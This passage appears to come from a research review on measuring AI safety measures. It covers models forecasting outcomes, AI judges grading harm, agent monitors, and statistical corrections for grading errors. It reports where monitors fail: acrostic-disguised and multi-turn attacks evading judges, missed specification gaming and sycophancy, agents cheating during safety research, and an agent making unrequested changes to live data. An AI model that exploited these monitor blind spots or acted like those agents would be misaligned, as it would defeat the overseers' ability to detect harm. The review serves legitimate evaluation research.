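| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Estimates made after seeing the finished work were no better at separating successes from failures than estimates made beforehand. If anything they were slightly worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident. Estimates made during the work were lower, but for GPT and Claude they fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. A developer who stopped every attempt when confidence dropped would therefore stop some that would have succeeded.

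Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a one-line fix failed after a reviewer without this instruction had given it an 85% chance of being right. A reviewer with the instruction had given it 25%, after finding that a later step would still drop the new data.

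For GPT, however, searching for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, by 11 and 12 percentage points, so the estimates became more pessimistic but no better at separating the two. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates against known results worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that searching for bugs did help them tell the two apart, but neither difference was statistically significant.

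Agreement between the models did not mean their predictions were accurate. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A model may also fail to notice a mistake when it makes one. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models state their confidence after each step of a mathematical solution, and found 2,017 cases in which the reasoning went wrong. At the first wrong step, average confidence was between 95% and nearly 100%. Confidence fell by ten points or more in fewer than 9% of cases for Llama and fewer than 2% for the other three models, so a safety measure that paused the model after such a drop would have missed almost all of these errors.

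The models could act on doubt when it came from outside. When Theron inserted a low confidence figure at the step where a model had gone wrong, the models corrected themselves 4 to 23 percentage points more often than with a high figure. Inserting a low figure after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning and reduced their success rate by up to 23 points. A good external checker could therefore help, but one that raised many false alarms might do more harm than good. The four models are small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models may be better at noticing their own mistakes.

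### Why skill at forecasting may not carry over

AI systems are much better at forecasting public events than at predicting their own behaviour. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, and it was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute describes similar progress on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

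But these tournaments provide a steady supply of answers, which developers lack when they estimate the effect of a safety measure. A typical question might be how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. The answer comes out within months, and the people who build the programs can then correct their errors. The results also show which programs to trust. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 programs scored about 12 points per question below the professionals, so the near-tie depended on knowing which ten were best. Without a similar record for questions about safety measures, a developer couldn't make that selection.

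Safety questions also tend to concern rare events. Suppose a model gives each of 30 safety measures a 1% chance of failure, but the true chance is 3%. There is a 40% chance that none fails, in which case the model's forecasts will look excellent. Many of the relevant facts are known only to the developer. Attackers also change their methods in response to a safety measure, and nothing much like this happens when forecasting car deliveries. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

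### Forecasting the results of experiments

Experiments on AI systems are a middle case, because their results are technical but arrive quickly. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 proposed changes on the performance of a machine-learning program. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). Kimi K3, the worst, got the direction right 69% of the time, with an R² of 0.13. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

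Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. This doesn't justify scaling the predictions up, because any imperfect forecaster appears to underestimate when the largest results are picked out afterwards. A developer has only the prediction to start from, and the same data imply that the real change averaged only about 0.8 times what Claude Opus 5.5 predicted (the R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). For the other four models, the figure was between 0.6 and 0.7. If forecasts about safety measures behave the same way, a developer should expect somewhat less improvement than the model predicts.

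*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing self-prediction on a safety question. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more broadly, and the paper tests whether forecasters can predict this from the data before training. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, measured with multiple-choice questions. Leading models that only read a sample of the data achieved an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Models forecasting the effect on themselves scored 0.448, but they were weaker models than the other forecasters, so their low score may reflect a general lack of forecasting skill.

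A more elaborate system did much better, with an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. A language model inspected the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula, fitted to known outcomes, then combined those ratings with how often that misbehaviour usually emerges and how often the model under study already showed it. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it choose the probability, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.206. Answering "22%" every time would have given a better Brier score, about 0.17, because misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases.

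Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose training examples to remove, which is itself a safety measure. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations. The researchers had to train and test the models to find out how much the filtering had helped.

Numerical risk models require more speculative forecasts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that simulated experts are appealing because a single risk model can take human specialists up to a month of part-time work. In this method, a language model receives the profile of a cybersecurity expert and a description of the hardest task that a hypothetical AI can do, then estimates a probability and gives its reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares such estimates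 with those of human experts for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The simulated experts may have underestimated the total risk, and they disagreed with one another less than the humans did.

The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent, which can be seen without knowing the true risk. The instructions said that the hypothetical AI could do every task up to the hardest one named, so naming a harder task should never lower the estimated risk. The human experts' estimates rose steadily with difficulty, but the simulated experts' estimates did not.

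Close agreement among models can make their guesses look more reliable than they are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models' estimates of this risk averaged 10.2%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the same question, the middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Nobody knows the right answer, and the models may agree because they were trained on much the same text.

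None of these studies compares a model's prediction of how much a particular safety measure will reduce harm with the measured reduction. For many measures, this would be fairly easy. Before testing a filter, a developer could ask the model what share of attacks will succeed with and without it, then run the attacks and record how far off the predictions were. Chen and colleagues' system improved little with more than about 1,000 known outcomes, which gives a rough idea of how many outcomes such a record might need.

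## How accurately do models grade harmful outputs and actions?

Most measurements of how well a safety measure works rely on a model to grade thousands of outputs, so they can't be more reliable than those grades. On ordinary test material, recent grading models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. They do much worse on material that attackers have disguised, and different grading models can produce very different rates of harm for the same outputs.

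### From test prompts to a rate of harm

Bloom, which Anthropic released to measure how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, is typical of how developers produce such figures. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as sabotaging a long task when instructed to. A model turns the description into test scenarios, then plays the user and simulates any tools while the model under test responds. A judge model reads each transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears, from 0 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For its published results, Anthropic used 100 transcripts per behaviour for each model, repeated the test three times, and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge.

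How a borderline output counts depends on both the rubric, which tells the judge what each score means, and the threshold. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) treats a partially successful attack as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counts a reply as harmful if it gives some relevant information with heavy caveats. But *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) scores partial compliance as 3 out of 5 and requires at least a 4 for a successful attack. The same reply could therefore raise the measured success rate in the first two studies but not in the third, even if every judge understood it perfectly.

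Small changes to the judge's instructions can also change the measured rate of harm. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' replies to 400 harmful requests using twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the same structure and framing, moved it by up to 20 percentage points. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, which made up a quarter of the test. The rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which version was the most accurate.

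### Agreement with people

Several research teams have compared their AI judges' verdicts with people's. In *DailySafe* (2026), which tests models in everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety verdicts in 269 of 300 cases (89.7%). *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a person who labelled 185 replies without seeing its verdicts, and also found close agreement. A simple search for telltale phrases missed most of the unsafe replies.

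Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because two graders who both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the person. The same paper also compared two judges with each other. They agreed on 95.2% of replies, but kappa was only 0.67 because they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues. The judge agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39.

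People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 transcripts of AI agents at work and agreed on 80.0% of them. GPT-5.4 agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, and 85.2% when both annotators gave the same label. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people gave a reply the same severity score, from 1 to 5, in 86.7% of comparisons, while pairs of people did so in 84.3%.

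A judge that disagrees with people no more than they disagree with one another can still bias a count of harmful outputs if its errors mostly go one way. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge graded 270 replies, missing 26 harmful ones and raising 10 false alarms. The paper says the judge misses about one violation in ten, but that is the misses divided by all 270 replies, including the harmless ones. The judge's reported precision implies that about 195 replies were harmful, so it missed about 13% of them.

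Other judges rate safe behaviour as unsafe. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people and judges differed most on safety. In telecom calls, three annotators gave agents between 0.79 and 1.0 for avoiding irreversible mistakes, while the judges gave them roughly 0.15 to 0.25. The judges sometimes treated handing a risky request to a human as a failure to finish the task, although it was the right thing to do in these calls. Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice. A developer therefore can't apply a correction worked out for one kind of test to another.

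ADVERSA looked at where judges disagree. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations in which an attacking model had up to ten rounds to obtain something harmful, and had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score every reply. In the four conversations where the attack succeeded, all three judges gave the decisive reply a 4 or a 5. They disagreed mostly over whether to score a refusal 1, for refusing flatly, or 2, for acknowledging the topic, which makes no difference to the success rate. They also differed in how often they gave a 3, for general information that nobody could act on, and this would change the result for a developer who counts partial compliance as harm. The sample is very small, and the study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

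### Disguised requests and hidden aims

Models that agree with people when grading ordinary replies may still be inaccurate when attackers disguise their requests. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful Chinese requests in 21 ways, collected 35,508 replies from four models, and had seven specialised safety judges grade them. A panel of general-purpose models provided the reference labels, and experts checked a sample. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. About 80% of the replies were safe, so labelling every reply safe would have been nearly as accurate as the best judge, which was right 83.6% of the time.

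The judges did worst on acrostics, which hide a harmful phrase in the first characters of successive lines. No judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe replies when the request was to write such text, or more than 26% when it was to extract a hidden answer. These two disguises also succeeded most often, producing unsafe replies 70% and 91% of the time. Whether some of the other misses are errors depends on the policy behind the labels. One reply faithfully translated a sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures, and the reference labels count that reply as unsafe because it carried no warning. A developer with a different policy might agree with the judge that passed it.

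The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* come from testing four older, specialised judge models on unusually hard cases. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, and they considered 78% of those harmless. But attacks can also produce this kind of selection. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags a single reply. With so many attempts, even a low rate of false alarms can make a failed attack look successful.

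An attacker can also obscure a request's purpose by spreading it over several turns. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gave three models roughly 4,300 such conversations and asked them to state the attacker's aim in one sentence, with a confidence level. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B were each right 44.1% of the time, with average confidence of 88% and 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best Brier score of the three, at 0.324 (lower is better), but it would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% confidence every time. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 86.5% across sets of conversations.

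The real accuracies are probably lower, because Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to decide which answers were right, and it was more lenient than human experts. They chose its threshold using 100 answers that two experts had labelled. At that threshold, GPT-4.1 accepted 53 of the answers, while the experts accepted 39. The models tested are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Kim and colleagues recommend telling the judge the aim whenever possible. A developer grading its own tests can easily do this, but a monitor watching real users usually has to infer the aim.

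Recalibrating a model's confidence so that it is right on average may not be enough, because it can still be wrong for some kinds of answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from computer-security questions. Among answers that a predictor had rated 70% to 80% likely to be correct, its average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Taking such features of the reasoning into account improved the predictions and also helped in a test on detecting unsafe replies.

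### Grading what agents do

An agent's misbehaviour can be harder to see than a harmful reply, because the finished work may look fine. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with an acceptable response to the same task. Twenty-two models classified each of the 3,010 responses as misbehaviour or not. The examples included open safety violations such as insecure code, sycophancy such as adopting a wrong answer the user suggested, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to look successful.

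The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The models therefore differed partly in strictness, but some did worse than others on both measures. Open violations were the easiest to catch. Requiring the models to quote evidence helped them catch more of these, but also sharply increased false alarms. The models often missed sycophancy. Stronger models may do better, since the test mostly covered cheaper ones. Developers are more likely to run cheaper models on large volumes of traffic.

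Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried to improve a small model by training it on known misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to 0%, with only 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only on insecure code would think it far more reliable than it was. Even when trained on all the available data, more than 150,000 examples, the model missed 70% of the specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

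*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by Apollo Research, tested stronger models. Apollo, an AI safety organisation that builds monitors, had a model insert failures into real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The failures were exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and broader safety and security problems. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Each model was told which type of failure to grade, but not where it was or how severe it was meant to be. This is more information than a real monitor would usually have. Because the test was built around inserted failures, it also shows little about how many false alarms the models would raise in ordinary sessions.

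Apollo compared the judges' scores with reference scores using Spearman's rank correlation and mean absolute error. Rank correlation measures whether a judge puts the sessions in the same order as the reference, with 1 meaning identical order. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference score, in points. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the smallest mean absolute error, 0.90 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 was about equally close. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to both at less than half the cost of Opus. Some small models were much worse, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on generally helped the small models. Most judges were most accurate on unwanted deletions and least accurate on ignored instructions.

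Some models were consistently harsher than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score too high, often treating a violation as a serious production incident regardless of context. Claude models tended to score low, often because they identified the violation correctly but discounted it when the work looked local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 usually scored higher than the other judges, but on average their scores were no higher than the reference.

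Two of Apollo's examples show how far the judges could differ. In one session, an agent that had only been asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran the full production system, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a shared file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token saved |
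|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the production run a 2 because the fix was correct and nothing had broken. GPT-5.5 gave both sessions a 7. If every score of 7 or more triggered an alert, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Claude Opus 4.8 would flag neither, even though Opus ranked the two in the right order.

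### Combining judges

Apollo found that averaging the scores of different models consistently worked better than running one model several times. A judge's error on a given session has a steady part, its bias, and a part that varies from run to run. Averaging n runs of the same judge reduces only the part that varies:

average squared error = bias² + variance / n

Averaging scores from several judges can partly cancel their different biases. In the token example, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were off by +1, −1 and +5 points. Their average score was 1.7 points too high, while a single judge was off by 2.3 points on average. For the production run, all three scores were too low, by 3, 2 and 1 points, so averaging them did not reduce the typical error of 2 points.

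Averaging gave modest gains across all the sessions. Combining GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the mean absolute error from 0.90 to 0.85, and the best group of three reduced it to 0.82. The best group for ranking had a correlation of 0.92. Apollo chose and measured these groups on the same sessions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. Averaging is more useful for saving money, because two cheap models together often beat one expensive model.

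All the best combinations included models from different developers, because models from the same family make similar mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors reached 0.78 among the Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though the Gemini models showed no such pattern. For two equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of c, averaging multiplies the spread of the errors by √((1 + c) / 2). This reduces the spread by 29% if the errors are independent but by only 6% if their correlation is 0.78, so one Claude model confirming another's verdict adds little evidence.

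Judges from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging the specialised judges' scores did not solve this problem, and for some kinds of request the judges nearly all agreed and were usually wrong. On cases that all the other judges had got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%, far worse than guessing.

The reference scores in Apollo Research's study have a similar weakness, because they also came from AI models. Several models scored each session and reviewed and corrected the scores. They had access to details of the inserted failure, which gave them an advantage over the judges. Apollo refined the process until its staff agreed with 99 out of 100 scores. But if the judges and the reference models make the same mistake, the study counts it as a correct answer. Scores from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93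 with each other, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference scores. Apollo advises using the results to compare judges, not to measure their absolute accuracy.

### Ranking, comparing and counting

Judges are accurate enough to help people decide which cases to read first, since that depends only on the order of the scores. On 40 transcripts that Anthropic staff had scored by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, but GPT-5's correlation was only 0.47. The main danger is that a judge will fail to recognise some forms of harm, such as an unsafe acrostic, and rank those cases so low that nobody reads them.

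Comparisons between two models or two safety measures are reasonably reliable if the difference is large. When Anthropic gave models instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, Bloom could tell the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model behaved much the same way as the altered one. Zhang's twelve sets of instructions also produced similar rankings of the six models, and DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe every time. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates, and their order changed with the wording in 84% of the resampled data sets.

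A comparison also requires the judge to make similar errors on both sets of outputs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* argues that its judge's missed cases make the new training method's advantage look smaller than it is. This is right if the judge misses about the same share of harmful replies from both methods. A safety measure can make those shares differ by changing what the outputs look like. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of circuit breakers, a defence that makes a model answer dangerous requests with meaningless text, which may confuse a judge. In one of the paper's comparisons of attacks, Best-of-N looked the most successful before the researchers corrected for false alarms and was the least successful afterwards. A developer comparing a system with and without a safety measure therefore needs some human labels from both versions.

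The share of outputs that an AI judge flags as harmful is weak evidence of the true rate of harm unless it is corrected for the judge's errors. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, about 20% of the replies to disguised requests were unsafe according to the reference labels, but one of the seven judges would have reported about 7% and another about 64%. Correcting a judge's count requires its sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of material, and developers often publish rates without them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing safety research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that Claude caught most of the cheating, because the agents tend to mention it in their written reasoning. But Anthropic gives no measured miss rate, and if Claude caught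 only half of the cheating, the true rate would be nearer 5%.

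## How do grading errors change the estimated effect of a safety measure?

Correcting for a judge's errors works only if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the safety measure. They may differ, because the measure can change how hard the remaining harm is to recognise. A measure can also look tens of times safer than it is if evaluators read too much into a test with no failures, or if they multiply the miss rates of measures that fail on the same cases.

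### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 40% of 2,000 test requests, and a new safety measure cuts this to 5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Before the measure, 800 replies are harmful. The judge flags 640 of them and 60 of the 1,200 harmless replies, so the measured rate is 35%. With the measure in place, 100 replies are harmful. The judge flags 80 of them and 95 of the 1,900 harmless replies, so the measured rate is 8.75%. The measured rate therefore falls by a factor of four, while the true rate falls by a factor of eight.

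The same calculation works for any rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Missed cases lower the observed rate and false alarms raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two cancel, which is 20% for this judge. The judge understates rates above 20% and overstates rates below it. It therefore understates the rate before this measure and overstates the rate after it, and both errors make the measure look less effective. Because of its false alarms, the judge would have reported a rate of 5% even if the measure had eliminated all harm, so it could never show more than a sevenfold improvement on the reported 35%.

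False alarms matter more as harm becomes rarer. In the example, they make up 9% of the flagged replies before the measure and 54% after it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If the true rate is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged cases false.

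### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.05, the true 5%. The same formula turns the earlier 35% back into 40%. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and here it is more than half of the measured 8.75%.

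The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.75 for this judge. It would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flagged harmful and harmless replies equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction magnifies any error in the other figures because it divides by J. If the observed rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is off by 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

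The correction formula can't be used when J = 0. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people then confirmed 23 defects in them. A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so J is 0 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. In a batch of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use the notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

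The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible, whenever the observed rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one data set, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. It estimated its judge's false-alarm rate at 3.2%, from 3 errors in 94 cases, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A developer who also sets negative results to zero should not report the zero as an absence of harm, because it may only mean that the false-alarm rate was overestimated.

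### How certain is the corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that covers both the test and the human labels. Let p be the observed rate among n replies, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. People have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless replies to estimate s and c. Then, approximately:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

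With 2,000 test replies and 100 labels each for harmless and harmful replies, the corrected estimate of 5% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. The measure may therefore have eliminated the harm, or left about twice as much as estimated. Testing more replies would barely reduce the margin, because about nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labels unequally to reduce that uncertainty. Their rule would assign 168 labels to harmless replies and 32 to harmful ones, which would cut the margin to about 4.6 points.

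Human labels alone, on 200 randomly chosen replies, would give a margin of error of about 3 points. Before the measure, when 40% of replies were harmful, the corrected judge did slightly better than human labels alone, with a margin of 6.1 points instead of 6.8. A successful safety measure therefore lowers the rate of harm to a range where this judge is less useful. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges improved on human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, improved on them.

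A developer can also combine the human labels with the judge's verdicts. A method called PPI++ starts with the rate of harm in a random, human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of replies in the full set than in the sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge adds little error. In the example, 200 labels and the judge's verdicts on all 2,000 replies would give a margin of about 2.5 points.

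Unlike PPI++, the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't need labels from the version of the system under test, so evaluators may be tempted to reuse labels from an earlier version. If the measure has cut the share of harmful replies from 40% to 5%, people would have to read about 2,000 of the new version's replies to find 100 harmful ones, compared with about 250 of the earlier version's.

### When the measure changes the harm that remains

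Lee and colleagues state that reusing old labels is valid only if the judge has the same error rate on harmful replies in both sets, and the same error rate on harmless ones. The correction still works if the share of harmful replies changes from 40% to 5%, but not if the kind of harm changes in a way that makes it easier or harder to spot.

A safety measure can easily make this assumption false. Suppose that 640 of the 800 harmful replies before the measure were blatant and 160 were subtle, and that the judge catches 90% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is then 0.80, as before. If the measure stops all the blatant replies and 60 of the subtle ones, the 100 harmful replies that remain are all subtle, so the same judge's sensitivity falls to 0.40.

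| | Before the measure | After, harm as obvious as before | After, only subtle harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Rate the judge reports | 35% | 8.75% | 6.75% |
| Rate after the original correction | 40% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Apparent reduction after correction | – | 8-fold | 17-fold |

The corrected figure is now less than half the true value, and the correction makes it look more trustworthy than the raw figure. With the sensitivity for the new replies, the formula would again give 5%: (0.0675 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.35.

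A safety measure can also lower the judge's specificity by making harmless replies look suspicious. If specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 while sensitivity stays at 0.80, the judge flags 13.5% of replies. The old correction turns this into 11.3%, more than double the true rate of 5%, so the measure looks much less effective than it is.

Using the same model as both filter and judge is the extreme case. If the model gives each reply the same verdict in both roles, the filter blocks the 700 replies that the judge would have flagged and lets through the 160 harmful ones that the judge would have missed. The measured rate of harm is then zero, although 8% of the original requests still produce a harmful reply. Using two different models from the same family may cause a milder version of this problem, since such models tend to make similar mistakes.

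The evidence that judges' error rates vary is stronger than the evidence that safety measures change them, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test the effect of defences. Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can give badly wrong results when one model's answers are harder to grade. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Without any correction, Gemma also appeared to be behind, but by only 12 or 13 points.

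This comparison used multiple-choice questions and two unrelated models, so the same model with and without a safety measure may differ less. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with its margin of error. A clear difference rules out using one correction for both systems, but failing to find one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe, especially when the two systems have similar rates.

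### What a test with no failures can prove

The better a safety measure works, the more likely a test is to find no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

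Suppose a model is given the results of 1,000 attacks, all blocked, and estimates that the safety measure works 99.99% of the time. The results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, thirty times the rate the model's estimate implies. Even if the measure failed on average once in every 1,000 attacks, there would be a 37% chance that all 1,000 were blocked. The estimate may also rest on other evidence, such as how similar measures perform, but the developer has to ask what that evidence is. The model's track record is unlikely to justify the estimate. Showing that claims it makes with 99.99% confidence are right that often would take about 30,000 such claims, all confirmed correct.

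Even a correct figure of 99.99% can mislead, because it describes a single attempt. An attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If a developer tests 300 rewordings of each of 100 attacks, and the rewordings of an attack all succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials count as only 100, and the bound is about 3% rather than 0.01%. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that when a study reports no harmful events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A grader that catches 80% of failures (a sensitivity of 0.80) raises the number of independent trials needed for a 0.01% bound from 30,000 to 37,500, and a sensitivity of 0.40 raises it to 75,000. With a specificity of 0.95,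 the grader would also produce about 1,500 false alarms per 30,000 trials, and people would have to check them all before concluding that there were no failures.

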